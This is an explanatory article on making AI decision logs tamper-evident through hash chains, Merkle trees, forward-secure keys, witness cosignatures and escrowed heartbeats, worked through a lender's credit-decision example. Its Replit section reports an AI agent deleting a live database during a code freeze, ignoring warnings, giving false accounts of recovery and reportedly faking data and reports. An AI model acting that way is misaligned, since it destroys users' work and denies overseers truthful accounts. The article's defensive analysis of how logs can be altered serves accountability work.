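# Proving that AI decision logs were not altered: witness signatures and escrowed heartbeats

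## What has to be proved, and who might alter the log

A decision log is the ordered record of an AI system's inputs, decisions and actions. Organisations keep them to trace faults, answer complaints and, in some fields, comply with the law. The organisation that runs the system, its operator, normally holds the log as well, and can edit it about as easily as any other file or database table. So when somebody disputes a decision, the main evidence about it comes from a party to the dispute.

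Cryptography cannot stop an operator from editing files on its own machines, but it can make the edits detectable. The operator links the records so that changing one also changes the fingerprint computed for every later record. Independent parties, called witnesses, check that the log has only grown and then sign short summaries of it. The operator also deposits signed summaries with an outside holder on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has happened since the last deposit. Each deposit is called an escrowed heartbeat. An operator who later edits an old record has to explain why the log no longer matches the summaries other people hold.

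### What the log holds, and why the operator's word is weak evidence

The fullest logs are those of AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, querying databases and calling other software. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each record eight fields: the action the model proposed, the automatic rule checks and their verdicts, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the source material and environment, the versions of the code, and the party that delegated the task. It deliberately omits the model's reasoning, because that varies between model versions, raises privacy problems and is something a provider may forbid logging. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard, requires a shorter list: the agent's identity, the class of action, the outcome and a level of trust. *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi,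 2026), a record format for AI software and robots, has fields for fingerprints of the model and its configuration, because the first question after an incident is which version of the model produced the output.

A credit decision needs less. Suppose a lender's AI makes 10,000 credit decisions a day, one every 8.64 seconds, starting at midnight. Each record holds the application data, the model version, the score, the outcome and any human override. The recorder, the software that captures each decision, writes the records in order. The lender sends a heartbeat every ten minutes, or 144 a day, and each covers about 69 new decisions. Decision 6,204, made at 14:53:14, is a refusal. Some months later the applicant complains, and someone wants to change the record, perhaps to show a lower income or a human review that never took place.

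Suppose the lender produces record 6,204 and vouches for it. According to Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, an auditor must then trust that the logging software worked correctly, that the operator did not modify the log afterwards, that the log is complete, and that its timestamps are accurate. This trust matters most when the operator has a reason to prefer a flattering record. Adding detail to the log does not remove the need for it. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post about the record-keeping article of the EU's AI Act, argues that a reader of an ordinary log can follow the operator's story but cannot test it. The post's writer makes a format for signed receipts and has an interest in promoting it, but the argument does not depend on that format.

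Even an honest lender that left record 6,204 alone may be unable to prove it. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted, reordered and forked entries at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events, as many as the lender writes in a day. As expected, a plain log with no integrity mechanism exposed none of the changes. An untouched plain log therefore looks the same as an altered one.

### The Replit deletion

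In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor and founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code on a user's instructions. After about nine days the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and said the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters during a freeze on changes.

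Much of the public account of the deletion comes from the agent's own chat messages, which Lemkin posted. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces several of them, and they are inconsistent. In one, the agent wrote that the system was working when Lemkin last logged in, that the database was now empty, and that something unknown had happened in between. In another, it wrote that it had found the database apparently empty, "panicked", and then run a command that brings a database's structure into line with the code, because the tool had reported no changes. In a third, it wrote "I destroyed all production data". If the database was already empty when the agent looked, the command it confessed to running did not empty it. An earlier command by the same agent may have done so, but the quoted messages are not enough to tell.

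A language model's account of its own past actions is newly generated text and may not be based on any record. The same agent also claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring one was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that the right course would have been to challenge the agent's statements. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent, at Lemkin's request, rated the severity of its own conduct at 95 out of 100, but this rating is no stronger as evidence than the agent's other statements.

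The people involved left gaps in the record too. The Stack noted that Lemkin had not published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the agent had deleted the data, offered a refund and promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit would therefore be investigating itself, using its own records. None of this reporting suggests that anyone at the company altered a log, but an outsider who doubted the postmortem would have had nothing to check it against.

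Bindschaedler and colleagues use the case to motivate their design and say a postmortem has to establish three things: which command ran, which rule check evaluated it, and whether a human approved. The chat messages also raise the question of when a query first returned nothing and what the agent had run before that. A complete log, with summaries held by outside parties since before the dispute began, would have settled that sequence, and neither Replit, Lemkin nor the agent could have revised the record. It would also have shown whether the instruction to freeze changes was in the agent's input at the time. A log can supply facts for the argument about blame but cannot decide it, since Lemkin had let an agent work on live data and Replit had kept development and live data in a single database.

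### Four possible editors

Back at the lender, four kinds of editor might change record 6,204, and they differ in what they can reach.

The lender, as operator, has the most power to alter the log. It owns the storage, backups, clocks and signing keys, and it chose the recorder. It can change a record, recompute every fingerprint that follows, sign the result again and hand over a file with no internal flaw. It can also keep two versions of the log and show the better one to the regulator, which is known as a split view. Sparysh and Verteletskyi acknowledge that their format does not defend against an owner who holds both the keys and the reference value for checking the log, an arrangement they call self-diagnostics. The lender cannot alter a copy that somebody else holds and will not give back.

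An insider, such as a database administrator or a manager with borrowed credentials, usually has access to the live table, sometimes to the backups, and seldom to the signing key if the lender keeps it in separate hardware. The edit will probably be small, such as a change to one field in one row. Ordinary internal controls, such as having a colleague compare the table with a copy the insider could not change, can work well when the lender wants to catch the culprit, but they are useless if the manager is doing what the lender wants.

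An outside intruder's ability to alter the log undetected depends mostly on when they break in. Bindschaedler and colleagues model an attacker who takes over the logging machine at time *t*<sub>c</sub> and can then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different readers. A summary sent off the machine before *t*<sub>c</sub> can still be used to detect changes to the entries it covers. There is no such check on entries written after *t*<sub>c</sub>, because the intruder controls the machine that writes them. If the lender's 15:00 heartbeat went out, an intruder who breaks in at 16:00 can't change decision 6,204 undetected.

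An AI agent with write access to its own log can alter it without any motive. Replit's agent could reach the live database during development sessions, and if its log had been in that database, a command that wiped the tables could have wiped the log too. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports a later accident in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, which backups only partly restored. An agent can also write false entries. Lemkin complained, according to The Register, that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The lender's scoring model only returns a number, but an agent that fetches documents and updates customer files may well hold credentials for the database that contains the log. The obvious precaution is to have a separate recorder intercept the agent's actions and store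 them where the agent has no write access.

The lender can do everything that the insider, the intruder and the agent can do inside its systems. A log that exposes the lender's edits therefore exposes theirs too, but a log that exposes theirs may not expose the lender's. For example, Amazon's cloud logging service, CloudTrail, issues digests that customers can use to check their log files. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that this scheme relies on trust in Amazon, and that such trust fails once the operator is a party to the dispute. Designing a log that exposes the operator's edits is harder and, unlike designing against the others, requires outsiders.

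### Hashes, signatures and tamper evidence

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. Sparysh and Verteletskyi, and Bindschaedler and colleagues, both use SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash. A slightly different input, such as a record with one digit of an income changed, gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs that share a hash. So anyone who kept the hash of record 6,204 from the day of the decision can later test whether the record the lender produces is identical to the original.

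How well that hash protects the record depends on where it is stored. A hash stored beside its record protects against little more than accidental changes, because an editor who can change the record can also compute a new hash and overwrite the old one.

A digital signature links a piece of data to a private key. The signer uses that key to produce the signature and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature belongs to exactly that data. A valid signature from the lender on record 6,204 shows that someone with the lender's private key signed those bytes, but not when. The lender can later sign a different version of the record, but it cannot forge a witness's signature.

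Signing a record also takes 45 to 61 times as much computation as hashing its header, and checking the signature takes 116 to 168 times as much, according to Sparysh and Verteletskyi. Their design therefore hashes every record and, where an outside service is available, signs only an occasional summary.

A log that combines hashes with outside signatures is tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-proof. The lender owns the disks, so it can always change the log, but a change leaves a mismatch that a checker can find. Somebody still has to check, and finding the mismatch does not restore the original. If the lender overwrites the payload (full content) of record 6,204 and no other copy exists, the surviving hash proves that the current text is wrong but gives no practical way to recover the original.

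These ideas are decades old. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* proposed time-stamping the data instead of the medium, in a way that would stop users from back-dating documents even with the time-stamping service's help. One of its solutions linked the hashes of successive documents in a chain. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2020), the company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times, whose copies are very hard to recall once sold. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) described a method for logs on machines that an attacker might capture. It takes little computation and makes entries from before the capture impossible to modify or destroy undetectably. Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013, set up public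 logs of the certificates that identify websites. It arranges the certificates' hashes in Merkle trees, which combine them into a single value at the top, so that outsiders can confirm that a log has only grown. "Escrowed heartbeat" is not an established term, but it combines older parts like these and needs no new cryptography. A heartbeat is a regular signal that a machine is still running, and escrow is the deposit of something with a neutral third party.

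### Four separate questions

The complaint about decision 6,204 could depend on whether the record is unchanged, whether any records are missing, whether the record existed at the stated time, or whether it is true. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another. Sparysh and Verteletskyi do not let software that checks their logs combine consistency, completeness and existence in time into a single pass or fail result. They exclude truth because no log format can establish it.

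Witnesses and heartbeats are best at detecting changes to existing records. Once an outside party holds a summary covering record 6,204, any edit to the record produces a hash that no longer matches the summary. The first heartbeat to cover the decision goes out at 15:00, 6 minutes and 46 seconds after the decision. During that exposure window, the lender can still rewrite the record without leaving a trace.

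Missing records are harder to detect, because the records that remain can all be intact. Sparysh and Verteletskyi removed the last record from a sample log of twelve, and the internal check still passed; only a comparison with a reference value from outside the log revealed the loss. Likewise, if the lender deleted every record after decision 6,203, anyone without the 15:00 heartbeat would find nothing wrong with the rest. The fixed schedule also helps. Kamimura notes that an auditor of an ordinary log cannot tell a period in which nothing happened from one whose records were deleted, whereas a lender that must issue a heartbeat every ten minutes cannot explain a gap by saying that nothing happened. But a decision that never reached the recorder appears in no summary, so outsiders cannot tell that it is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that their system does not aim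 for completeness in this sense.

The danger with time is that an operator with its own keys can invent a consistent history of last March at any later date, with every hash and signature valid. Only an observation made in March by someone else rules that out. The 15:00 heartbeat shows that record 6,204 existed by 15:00, and the record's absence from the 14:50 heartbeat shows that it had not entered the log by 14:50. Neither heartbeat shows that the AI decided at 14:53:14, which remains the recorder's claim.

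Neither witnesses nor heartbeats can show that a record is true. If the recorder wrote down an income of 24,000 when the applicant had entered 42,000, the false figure will pass every later check. But the heartbeat limits when a lender can write a false record. To falsify the record of decision 6,204, the lender must act before 15:00 on the day of the decision, months before it learns which one of 10,000 applicants will complain.

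## Recording, chaining and summarising the decisions

The lender's recorder writes each decision as a record, converts it to bytes and links it to the previous record. Every ten minutes, it summarises the whole log as a single hash, which the lender signs before an outsider signs or stores it. A mistake in these steps can let someone alter part of a record without detection, and outside signatures cannot fix this later.

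### The fields of a record

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a record format whose action types include credit decisions. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Under SCITT, an organisation signs statements and registers them with a separate log service. In Emirdag's profile, each statement records one action by an AI agent. The agent's operator signs the record, and an independent custodian adds it to a chain and returns a signed receipt.

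An action needs a record if it moves money, makes or changes a contract, involves regulated data, commits another system to something hard to undo, or materially affects a person's rights or interests. A refusal of credit meets the last test. The main fields of record 6,204 might look like this:

| Field | Content for decision 6,204 |
|---|---|
| Action type | `credit_decision` |
| Agent identifier | `credit-scorer`, which stays the same through restarts and model updates |
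| Agent version | Name and version of the model and of the software that runs it |
| Input hash | SHA-256 hash of the application as the model received it |
| Input summary (optional) | Income 42,000; no name |
| Outcome state | `completed` |
| Outcome hash | SHA-256 hash of the model's raw output |
| Outcome summary (optional) | Score 540, refused |
| Tool calls | Empty, because this model only returns a score |
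| Policy references | Version of the lending rules in force |
| Redaction receipts | Hash of the applicant's name, which the recorder removed |
| Time of the action | 14:53:13.920 |
| Time of capture | A few milliseconds later |

The outcome state shows only whether the action finished, so a refusal counts as `completed`. The word "refused" appears in the optional summary and in the raw output. A record without the summary would comply with the profile but would not show what the model decided, so the lender should always fill in the summary. The lender also has to store the application and the raw output separately, since the record contains only their hashes.

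Emirdag's format has no field for human approval. The closest fields hold the agent's permissions and the chain of authority behind it, which exist before the action and don't show that anybody looked at the result. Sharif does provide such a field, with a pseudonym for the person, the reason for the override and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. If someone reviews the refusal a day later, the lender should write a new record that points back to 6,204 and leave the old one alone. An invented review would then have to enter at the current end of the log, and its position would show how late it arrived. (The example assumes that the lender logs later reviews separately, so that record numbers match decision numbers.)

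The operator supplies both times in the table. Emirdag's custodian rejects a record if the action time is later than the capture time, or if the capture time is more than 300 seconds from the time of submission. The lender could still submit a decision an hour late with a fresh capture time, but the hour between the two times would be visible. The format also has a field for the time the custodian admitted the record. That field has to stay empty in the hashed copy because filling it in later would change the hash, so the receipt carries the admission time instead.

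### Why the bytes must match exactly

A hash function works on bytes, and the same record can be written as different bytes. One program might write part of record 6,204 as `{"income":42000,"outcome":"refused"}` and another as `{"outcome": "refused", "income": 42000.0}`. A person would read the same facts in both, but their hashes would differ. If the lender hashes one form in March and an auditor's software rebuilds the other from the database in September, the check fails although nobody changed the record. This would make an honest lender look guilty, and a dishonest lender could blame formatting for a mismatch caused by tampering.

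The usual remedy is a canonical form, a set of rules that leaves only one way to write each record. Emirdag and Sharif both use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JSON is the text format of the two snippets above). It sorts the field names, removes unnecessary spaces and sets one format for numbers, so both snippets become the 36-byte version. Sharif forbids any other scheme because programs using different schemes could not check each other's chains.

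Canonical JSON still leaves some choices open. It treats the number 42000 and the text "42000" as different values, and an empty field as different from a missing one, so the log format has to specify which to use in each case. Emirdag's schema defines its hashes as raw bytes, a type that JSON lacks, but does not specify whether to write them in hexadecimal or another notation. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) allows a time to be text or a number, so the same moment has at least two valid encodings.

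The lender can avoid most of this trouble by storing the exact bytes that the recorder hashed and handing them over in a dispute. Emirdag's check works on the stored bytes without rebuilding the record. Canonical form then matters mainly when the stored bytes are gone and someone has to reconstruct them from database columns.

### Linking each record to the one before

A hash chain gives each record a hash that also depends on the previous hash:

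h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, applied to the bytes of record *i* followed by the previous hash. The first record has no predecessor, so h(0) is a fixed value, usually 32 zero bytes. Since h(6,204) goes into h(6,205), which goes into h(6,206), the last hash of the day depends on all 10,000 records and their order.

Emirdag splits the calculation in two, with a content hash c(i) that goes into the chain hash h(i):

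```
c(i) = SHA-256(payload of record i)
h(i) = SHA-256(c(i), h(i−1), time of action i, agent identifier)
```

The payload consists of the fields in the table above. A separate header holds the two hashes, the previous chain hash, the time, the agent identifier and a sequence number. A custodian can therefore check the chain from the headers alone, without seeing anyone's income. Emirdag also specifies the size and byte order of each input: 32 bytes for each hash, 8 for the time, and 4 for the length of the identifier, followed by the identifier itself. For `credit-scorer`, the inputs total 89 bytes, and any two correct programs will produce the same chain hash from them.

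A checker then goes through four steps for each record:

1. Hash the payload and compare the result with the content hash in the header.
2. Recompute the chain hash from the four values in the header and compare it with the stored one.
3. Verify the operator's signature, which covers both header and payload.
4. Confirm that the sequence number is one higher than in the previous record. (Numbering starts at zero, so decision 6,204 has sequence number 6,203.)

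None of these four steps compares the previous hash in a record's header with the chain hash of the record before it. Emirdag evidently intends this comparison, because the preceding chain hash is on the list of what a checker needs and the custodian must confirm continuity before admitting a record. But a checker that implemented only the four steps would accept a replacement for record 6,204 with a valid new signature, even though record 6,205 still contained the original record's hash. The lender's checker should add the comparison.

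Suppose someone lowers the income in record 6,204 from 42,000 to 24,000. With the comparison added, the result depends on how much else the editor replaces:

| What the editor replaces | Where the check first fails |
|---|---|
| The payload of record 6,204 | Content hash of 6,204 |
| The payload and the content hash | Chain hash of 6,204 |
| The payload and both hashes | Signature on 6,204 |
| The whole record, with a valid new signature | Link from 6,205 back to 6,204 |
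| Record 6,204 and every later record, all with valid new signatures | Nowhere |

The signature covers the sequence number but the chain hash does not, so someone with the signing key could renumber the records without changing any chain hash. This would do little damage, because the links would still fix the order. However, an outsider who holds only a chain hash cannot tell how many records it covers, so a summary for outsiders should state that number separately.

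Chaining also means the recorder must complete records one at a time, because it cannot finish a record without the previous record's hash. At one decision every 8.64 seconds, this does not delay the lender. An operator with many decisions per second has to queue them or run several agents, each with its own chain, as in Emirdag's profile. Separate chains do not show the order of decisions across agents, so settling a dispute about which of two agents acted first would depend on their clocks.

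### Rewriting the chain and cutting off its end

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of a bare chain. Ninety days after the decision, the log holds 900,000 records. To hide the edit, the lender must recompute and re-sign record 6,204 and the 893,796 after it, which a computer can do in minutes. A database administrator without the signing key can't get past the third row.

The rewritten chain would still not match a copy of h(6,250) that anyone else had kept since 15:00 that day. Emirdag's profile relies on this mismatch. The custodian's receipts contain chain hashes, and Emirdag warns that the protection is void if one organisation is both operator and custodian.

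Deleting records from the end of the log is even easier, because the remaining records still form a valid chain and need no recomputation. Nobody would do this months later, since 90 days of missing decisions are hard to overlook, but it suits someone who acts quickly. At 14:56 the lender could delete the last few records and carry on logging, and the next applicant's decision would become the new record 6,204.

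Sharif recommends that each agent session should end with a closing record in the log itself, containing the number of records and a hash over all their hashes. If the closing record is missing, the session counts as "orphaned", as it would after a crash, and the monitoring software adds a substitute. Someone who deletes the end of the log can therefore claim that the system crashed, and an operator can write a new closing record for the shortened log. Sharif also recommends storing the session hash in a separate system, but the closing record protects against tampering by the operator only if someone else runs that system.

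### Other formats for agent logs

Several people submitted formats for agent logs to the IETF in 2026. Those discussed here, including Emirdag's, are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and the IETF does not endorse. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews or replaces it, and the versions described here expired between late August and mid-October 2026. Under their standard notice, others may cite them only as "work in progress". An organisation that adopts one must check the design for itself, and some of the designs have serious gaps.

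Sharif's format, Agent Audit Trail, puts the hash of each complete record, including any signature, into the next record. The chain therefore doesn't protect the newest record until another one follows it. A signature would protect it in the meantime, but signatures are optional. The format also allows an operator to replace a record's content with a deletion notice, which contains the old record's hash so that checking software can accept the broken link. The notice also keeps the old signature, but this no longer matches the content, so it can't be used to identify who made the deletion.

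*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) has a much larger gap. Its hash covers seven fields: the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash. It omits the agent's inputs, outputs and errors. Somebody could change the income in the lender's log, or turn the refusal into an approval, and both the chain and the signature would still pass, because the signature only covers the row hashes. Stone states elsewhere in the draft that "modification of any field is detectable", but the draft's own formula contradicts this.

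Stone also joins the seven fields with colons, so different rows can produce the same text and share a hash even if SHA-256 is unbroken. For example, an action type of `a:b` with the tool `c` gives the same text as `a` with `b:c`. Emirdag's fixed lengths prevent this.

*COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) hashes every file from an agent's run into one value, the "witness root". The format records calls that a rule blocked as well as those that went through, which would help an investigator find out what an agent tried to do. The name is misleading because the software that records the run also computes the root, and no independent witness takes part unless the operator registers the value elsewhere. The software computes the root only when the run ends, so an operator could alter the early steps of a long run before committing to anything. The protocol also requires a replay of the run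 to produce the same root. But the hashed files include the start and finish times, so even a perfect replay would fail unless it copied those times from the original.

Birkholz and colleagues instead define a common format for agent conversations from different vendors, and the operator signs the entire conversation as one object. This suits an exchange between a user and a coding agent better than a stream of 10,000 separate credit decisions.

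Of these formats, Emirdag's fits the lender best, as long as the checker also compares the links. Its hash covers the whole payload, it requires signatures, and its header lets outsiders check the chain without reading the applications.

### Keys that the recorder erases

A thief who obtains the lender's signing key can rewrite the whole chain, as in the last row of the table of edits. Emirdag requires the lender to keep the key in a hardware security module, which signs on request without releasing the key, and to replace the key at least once a year. A thief who still obtained a key after eleven months of use could sign false records for any date in those eleven months.

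Forward-secure keys shrink that period to minutes or less. The recorder uses a key briefly, derives the next one from it with a one-way function and erases the old one. In the scheme of Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, this happens after every entry. The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it extends the hash chain, computes a tag over the new chain hash, and replaces the key:

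```
tag(i)   = MAC(key(i), h(i))
key(i+1) = H("Increment Hash", key(i))
```

MAC stands for message authentication code, a keyed hash that only someone with the key can produce or check. Suppose the lender used this scheme and an intruder broke in at 16:00, when the log held 6,667 records. The intruder would find the key for record 6,668 and could derive every later one. But the hash function cannot be reversed, so the intruder could not compute the key for record 6,204 or a valid tag for an altered version of that record. The trusted machine still has the starting key and can derive all the others.

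Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, gave a general theory of such schemes. They defined forward security for two parties who share a key, proved several constructions secure, and applied them to access logs on machines that someone might break into. The theory assumes that the machine destroys old keys, which is hard to guarantee because a backup or virtual machine snapshot may still contain them.

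Unlike a thief, the lender is there from the beginning, so it can copy the starting key before the first decision and forge any record it likes. Forward-secure keys therefore protect the log against intruders and some insiders, but not against the lender. Keyed tags are also poor evidence in a dispute between two parties, because anyone who can check a tag can also produce one. If a regulator held the key, the lender could accuse the regulator of forgery. Forward-secure signatures avoid that particular problem because anyone can check them with a public key.

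Forward-secure keys don't prevent an intruder from cutting off the end of the log either. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik showed that the schemes of Schneier and Kelsey and of Bellare and Yee share this weakness. Each tag protects the entries up to that point, but no tag covers the whole log, and the trusted machine cannot determine how many entries to expect. It could if the logging machine wrote entries at a fixed rate, but Ma and Tsudik reject that solution as wasteful because most events come at irregular intervals. The lender's heartbeats provide the same benefit with less waste, since decisions can enter the log whenever they happen and only the summaries have to follow a schedule.

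Ma and Tsudik also describe an attack that succeeds when a checker tests only the newest tag. After the break-in at 16:00, the intruder changes record 6,204 and recomputes the chain hashes from there on. The tags on records 6,204 to 6,667 no longer match, and the intruder cannot replace them but can compute a valid tag for record 6,668. Testing every tag exposes the forgery, but a checker who verifies the chain and then tests only the newest tag, assuming that it authenticates all the earlier records, will accept it.

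Their own design folds each new tag into one running tag and erases the separate ones. An intruder can keep the running tag or discard it and start again, but cannot remove the last few entries from it. But checking a single entry requires checking the whole log. The design is also weaker against an operator, whose backups contain earlier running tags that still match the log as it stood when each was saved.

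### The flaws in journald

Almost all modern Linux distributions include journald, the logging service of the systemd software suite. Since 2012 it has offered log sealing, in which the machine tags its recent entries with a key that changes every 15 minutes by default. The administrator keeps the verification key on another machine. *Practical Secure Logging* (Marson and Poettering, 2013) describes sealing's key generator, which lets a checker compute the key for any period without computing all the keys in between.

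Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found three flaws that had been in journald's log sealing from the start. The most serious was that the checking tool rejected entries dated after the sealing key's period, but not entries dated before it. An intruder at 16:00 could therefore rewrite an entry from 14:53, seal it with the 16:00 key and pass the check, which changing the keys was meant to prevent.

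A period without entries also left no trace in the file, so an intruder could remove the last sealed entries and resume logging as if nothing had happened. The remaining flaw concerned the indexes that journald uses to filter messages, for example by service. The seals do not cover these indexes, and the tool checked them incompletely. An administrator could therefore verify the log successfully and still miss an entry in a filtered search, even though it was in the file.

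In all three cases the cryptography was sound, and the faults were in how the software used it. They remained for eleven years in a program that runs on a vast number of machines. To stop truncation, Dörre and Ottenhues recommended sealing every period even if nothing had happened in it, which is also the reason for using a heartbeat. The maintainers adopted fixes for the re-sealing and truncation flaws in systemd version 255, in December 2023. The truncation fix is weaker than the one Dörre and Ottenhues recommended, because if journald stopped during the last full period before a break-in, an intruder can still remove the entries that followed the stop.

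The severity of these flaws is disputed. According to *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, an entry in the United States' National Vulnerability Database, the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. SUSE, which publishes a Linux distribution, scores the truncation flaw at 2.3 out of 10, while the national database scores it at 5.3. SUSE assumes that the attacker needs local access and high privileges. This is reasonable for most Linux users, but the lender always has both on its own machines, so the flaw would deserve a higher score in a log that is meant to expose its operator.

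### Merkle trees

A hash chain summarises the records correctly, but checking one record against it can take a lot of data. Suppose a regulator holds only the chain hash of record 900,000 and wants to confirm that it covers record 6,204. The lender has to supply the content hash and time of all 893,796 later records, about 36 megabytes. Emirdag avoids this by having the custodian issue a receipt for every record, and describes the chain hash in the receipt as equivalent to a Merkle inclusion proof. That is true only for someone who trusts the custodian's signature on that receipt. Connecting the record to any other hash still requires working through the chain.

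A Merkle tree does the same job with 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define a tree that the lender can use. Each record gets a leaf hash. The lender hashes the leaves together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the root. With eight records and leaf hashes L1 to L8, the calculation is:

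```
N(1–2) = H(L1, L2)           N(3–4) = H(L3, L4)
N(5–6) = H(L5, L6)           N(7–8) = H(L7, L8)

N(1–4) = H(N(1–2), N(3–4))   N(5–8) = H(N(5–6), N(7–8))

root   = H(N(1–4), N(5–8))
```

Laurie and colleagues put one byte in front of the data when hashing a leaf and a different byte when hashing a pair, so nobody can pass off a value from the middle of the tree as a record. The lender can make each leaf from a record's header, which contains the hash of the payload. The root then covers the payload as well, and an outsider can check the tree without seeing any applications.

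An inclusion proof shows that a record is under a given root. For record 6, the lender hands over the record and three hashes: L5, N(7–8) and N(1–4). The checker hashes the record to get L6, combines it with L5 to get N(5–6), combines that with N(7–8) to get N(5–8), and combines that with N(1–4) to get a root. If this matches the root the checker already holds, the record was in the log when the lender computed that root. A changed record would give a different L6, so the lender would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which is infeasible.

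A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the log had six records at one checkpoint and eight at the next. The earlier root was H(N(1–4), N(5–6)). For the proof, the lender supplies N(1–4), N(5–6) and N(7–8). From N(1–4) and N(5–6) the checker rebuilds the earlier root, and by adding N(7–8) it rebuilds the later one:

```
earlier root = H(N(1–4), N(5–6))
later root   = H(N(1–4), H(N(5–6), N(7–8)))
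```

Both calculations use the same N(1–4) and N(5–6), so the first six records must be the same in both logs. If the lender had changed record 3 between the two checkpoints, the earlier root would require the old value of N(1–4) and the later root a new one, so no single value would work in both calculations. The same check exposes a deleted, inserted or reordered record among the first six, and the checker doesn't need to see the records.

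Few logs have exactly eight records, or any other power of two. Laurie and colleagues split the tree so that the number of records on the left is the largest power of two below the total, then split the right side by the same rule. At 15:00 the lender's log holds 6,250 records, so the first split puts 4,096 on the left and 2,154 on the right. An inclusion proof at that size needs at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. Record 6,204 is in a shallower part of the tree and needs only nine, or 288 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the maximum.

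Consistency proofs are just as small. The 14:50 heartbeat covered 6,181 records, and ten hashes (320 bytes) are enough to show that the 6,250 records at 15:00 begin with the same 6,181. If the lender altered record 6,204 at 15:05, it could still compute a valid tree over the 6,320 records in the log at 15:10, but it could not produce a consistency proof between that tree and the one from 15:00.

The hash chain is not essential once there is a Merkle tree, because the root already fixes the content and order of the records. It is still worth keeping because it adds little overhead and works between checkpoints. If a database administrator without the signing key edits record 6,204 at 14:55, the signed chain exposes the change even though the lender has not yet computed the root covering that record.

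### Signing a checkpoint

The lender puts the root into a checkpoint with the log's name, the number of records and the time, because the root alone does not show these details. It then signs the whole checkpoint. Laurie and colleagues call the equivalent statement in Certificate Transparency a signed tree head. The 15:00 checkpoint contains a record count of 6,250, a 32-byte root, the time and a signature, which takes 64 bytes with the type of key that Emirdag requires. A checkpoint fits in a few hundred bytes, however large the log becomes.

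The record count in a checkpoint makes truncation visible. A log that ends at record 6,203 cannot match a checkpoint for 6,250, even if every remaining record is intact. The signature prevents the lender from disowning the checkpoint later, unless the lender can show that somebody stole the key. The checkpoint's time still comes only from the lender's own clock.

The lender can also sign a second checkpoint for 15:00 with the same number of records but a different root. The two signatures would prove that the lender had made incompatible statements about its log, but only to someone who had seen both. As long as the first checkpoint exists only on the lender's machines, the lender can delete it and sign another.

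## Having independent witnesses sign the log

Even after an outsider has a copy of the 15:00 checkpoint, the lender can send a different version to someone else. To prevent this, each witness signs a checkpoint only if it is consistent with the last one that witness saw, and anyone relying on the log accepts only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed.

### Split views

Suppose the lender keeps two logs from the first day. The log it shows the regulator records a human review for every refusal, but the log it uses to answer applicants shows no review for most of them. Every ten minutes the lender adds the new decisions to both logs and signs a checkpoint for each log.

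The regulator can recompute every hash, verify every signature and follow every consistency proof, and every check will pass. An applicant's lawyer who runs the same checks on the other log will also find nothing wrong. Because each log is internally consistent, checking only one of them cannot reveal the fraud.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) call this equivocation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. The regulator and the lawyer could expose it by comparing their 15:00 checkpoints, but they may never hear of each other, and the lender decides what to send to whom.

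Valsorda writes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that protecting against split views used to be the hardest part of building such a log, because an operator generally can't do it alone. CoSi, an early protocol for joint signing, was designed for large, widely distributed groups of witnesses, who could also refuse to sign statements that broke a known policy. In later designs, a witness checks only that existing entries stay unchanged as the log grows, so the same witness can serve logs of software packages, website certificates or credit decisions without understanding any of them.

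### What a witness does

Maintainer (2026), in *The Agent Record*, a draft standard for logs of AI agents, gives the procedure in five steps. At 15:00, a witness to the lender's log would do the following:

1. Fetch the newest checkpoint, which covers 6,250 records.
2. Verify the lender's signature with a public key obtained separately. If the key arrived together with the checkpoint, an impostor could supply both.
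3. Check consistency with the last checkpoint this witness saw, the one from 14:50.
4. Sign the log's name, the record count and the root. This signature is a cosignature.
5. Publish the cosignature where the lender cannot write, so that the lender can't remove it later.

In Valsorda's system, the operator sends each checkpoint and its consistency proof to the witnesses, which return their cosignatures in less than a second. A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint of each log, so it costs very little to run.

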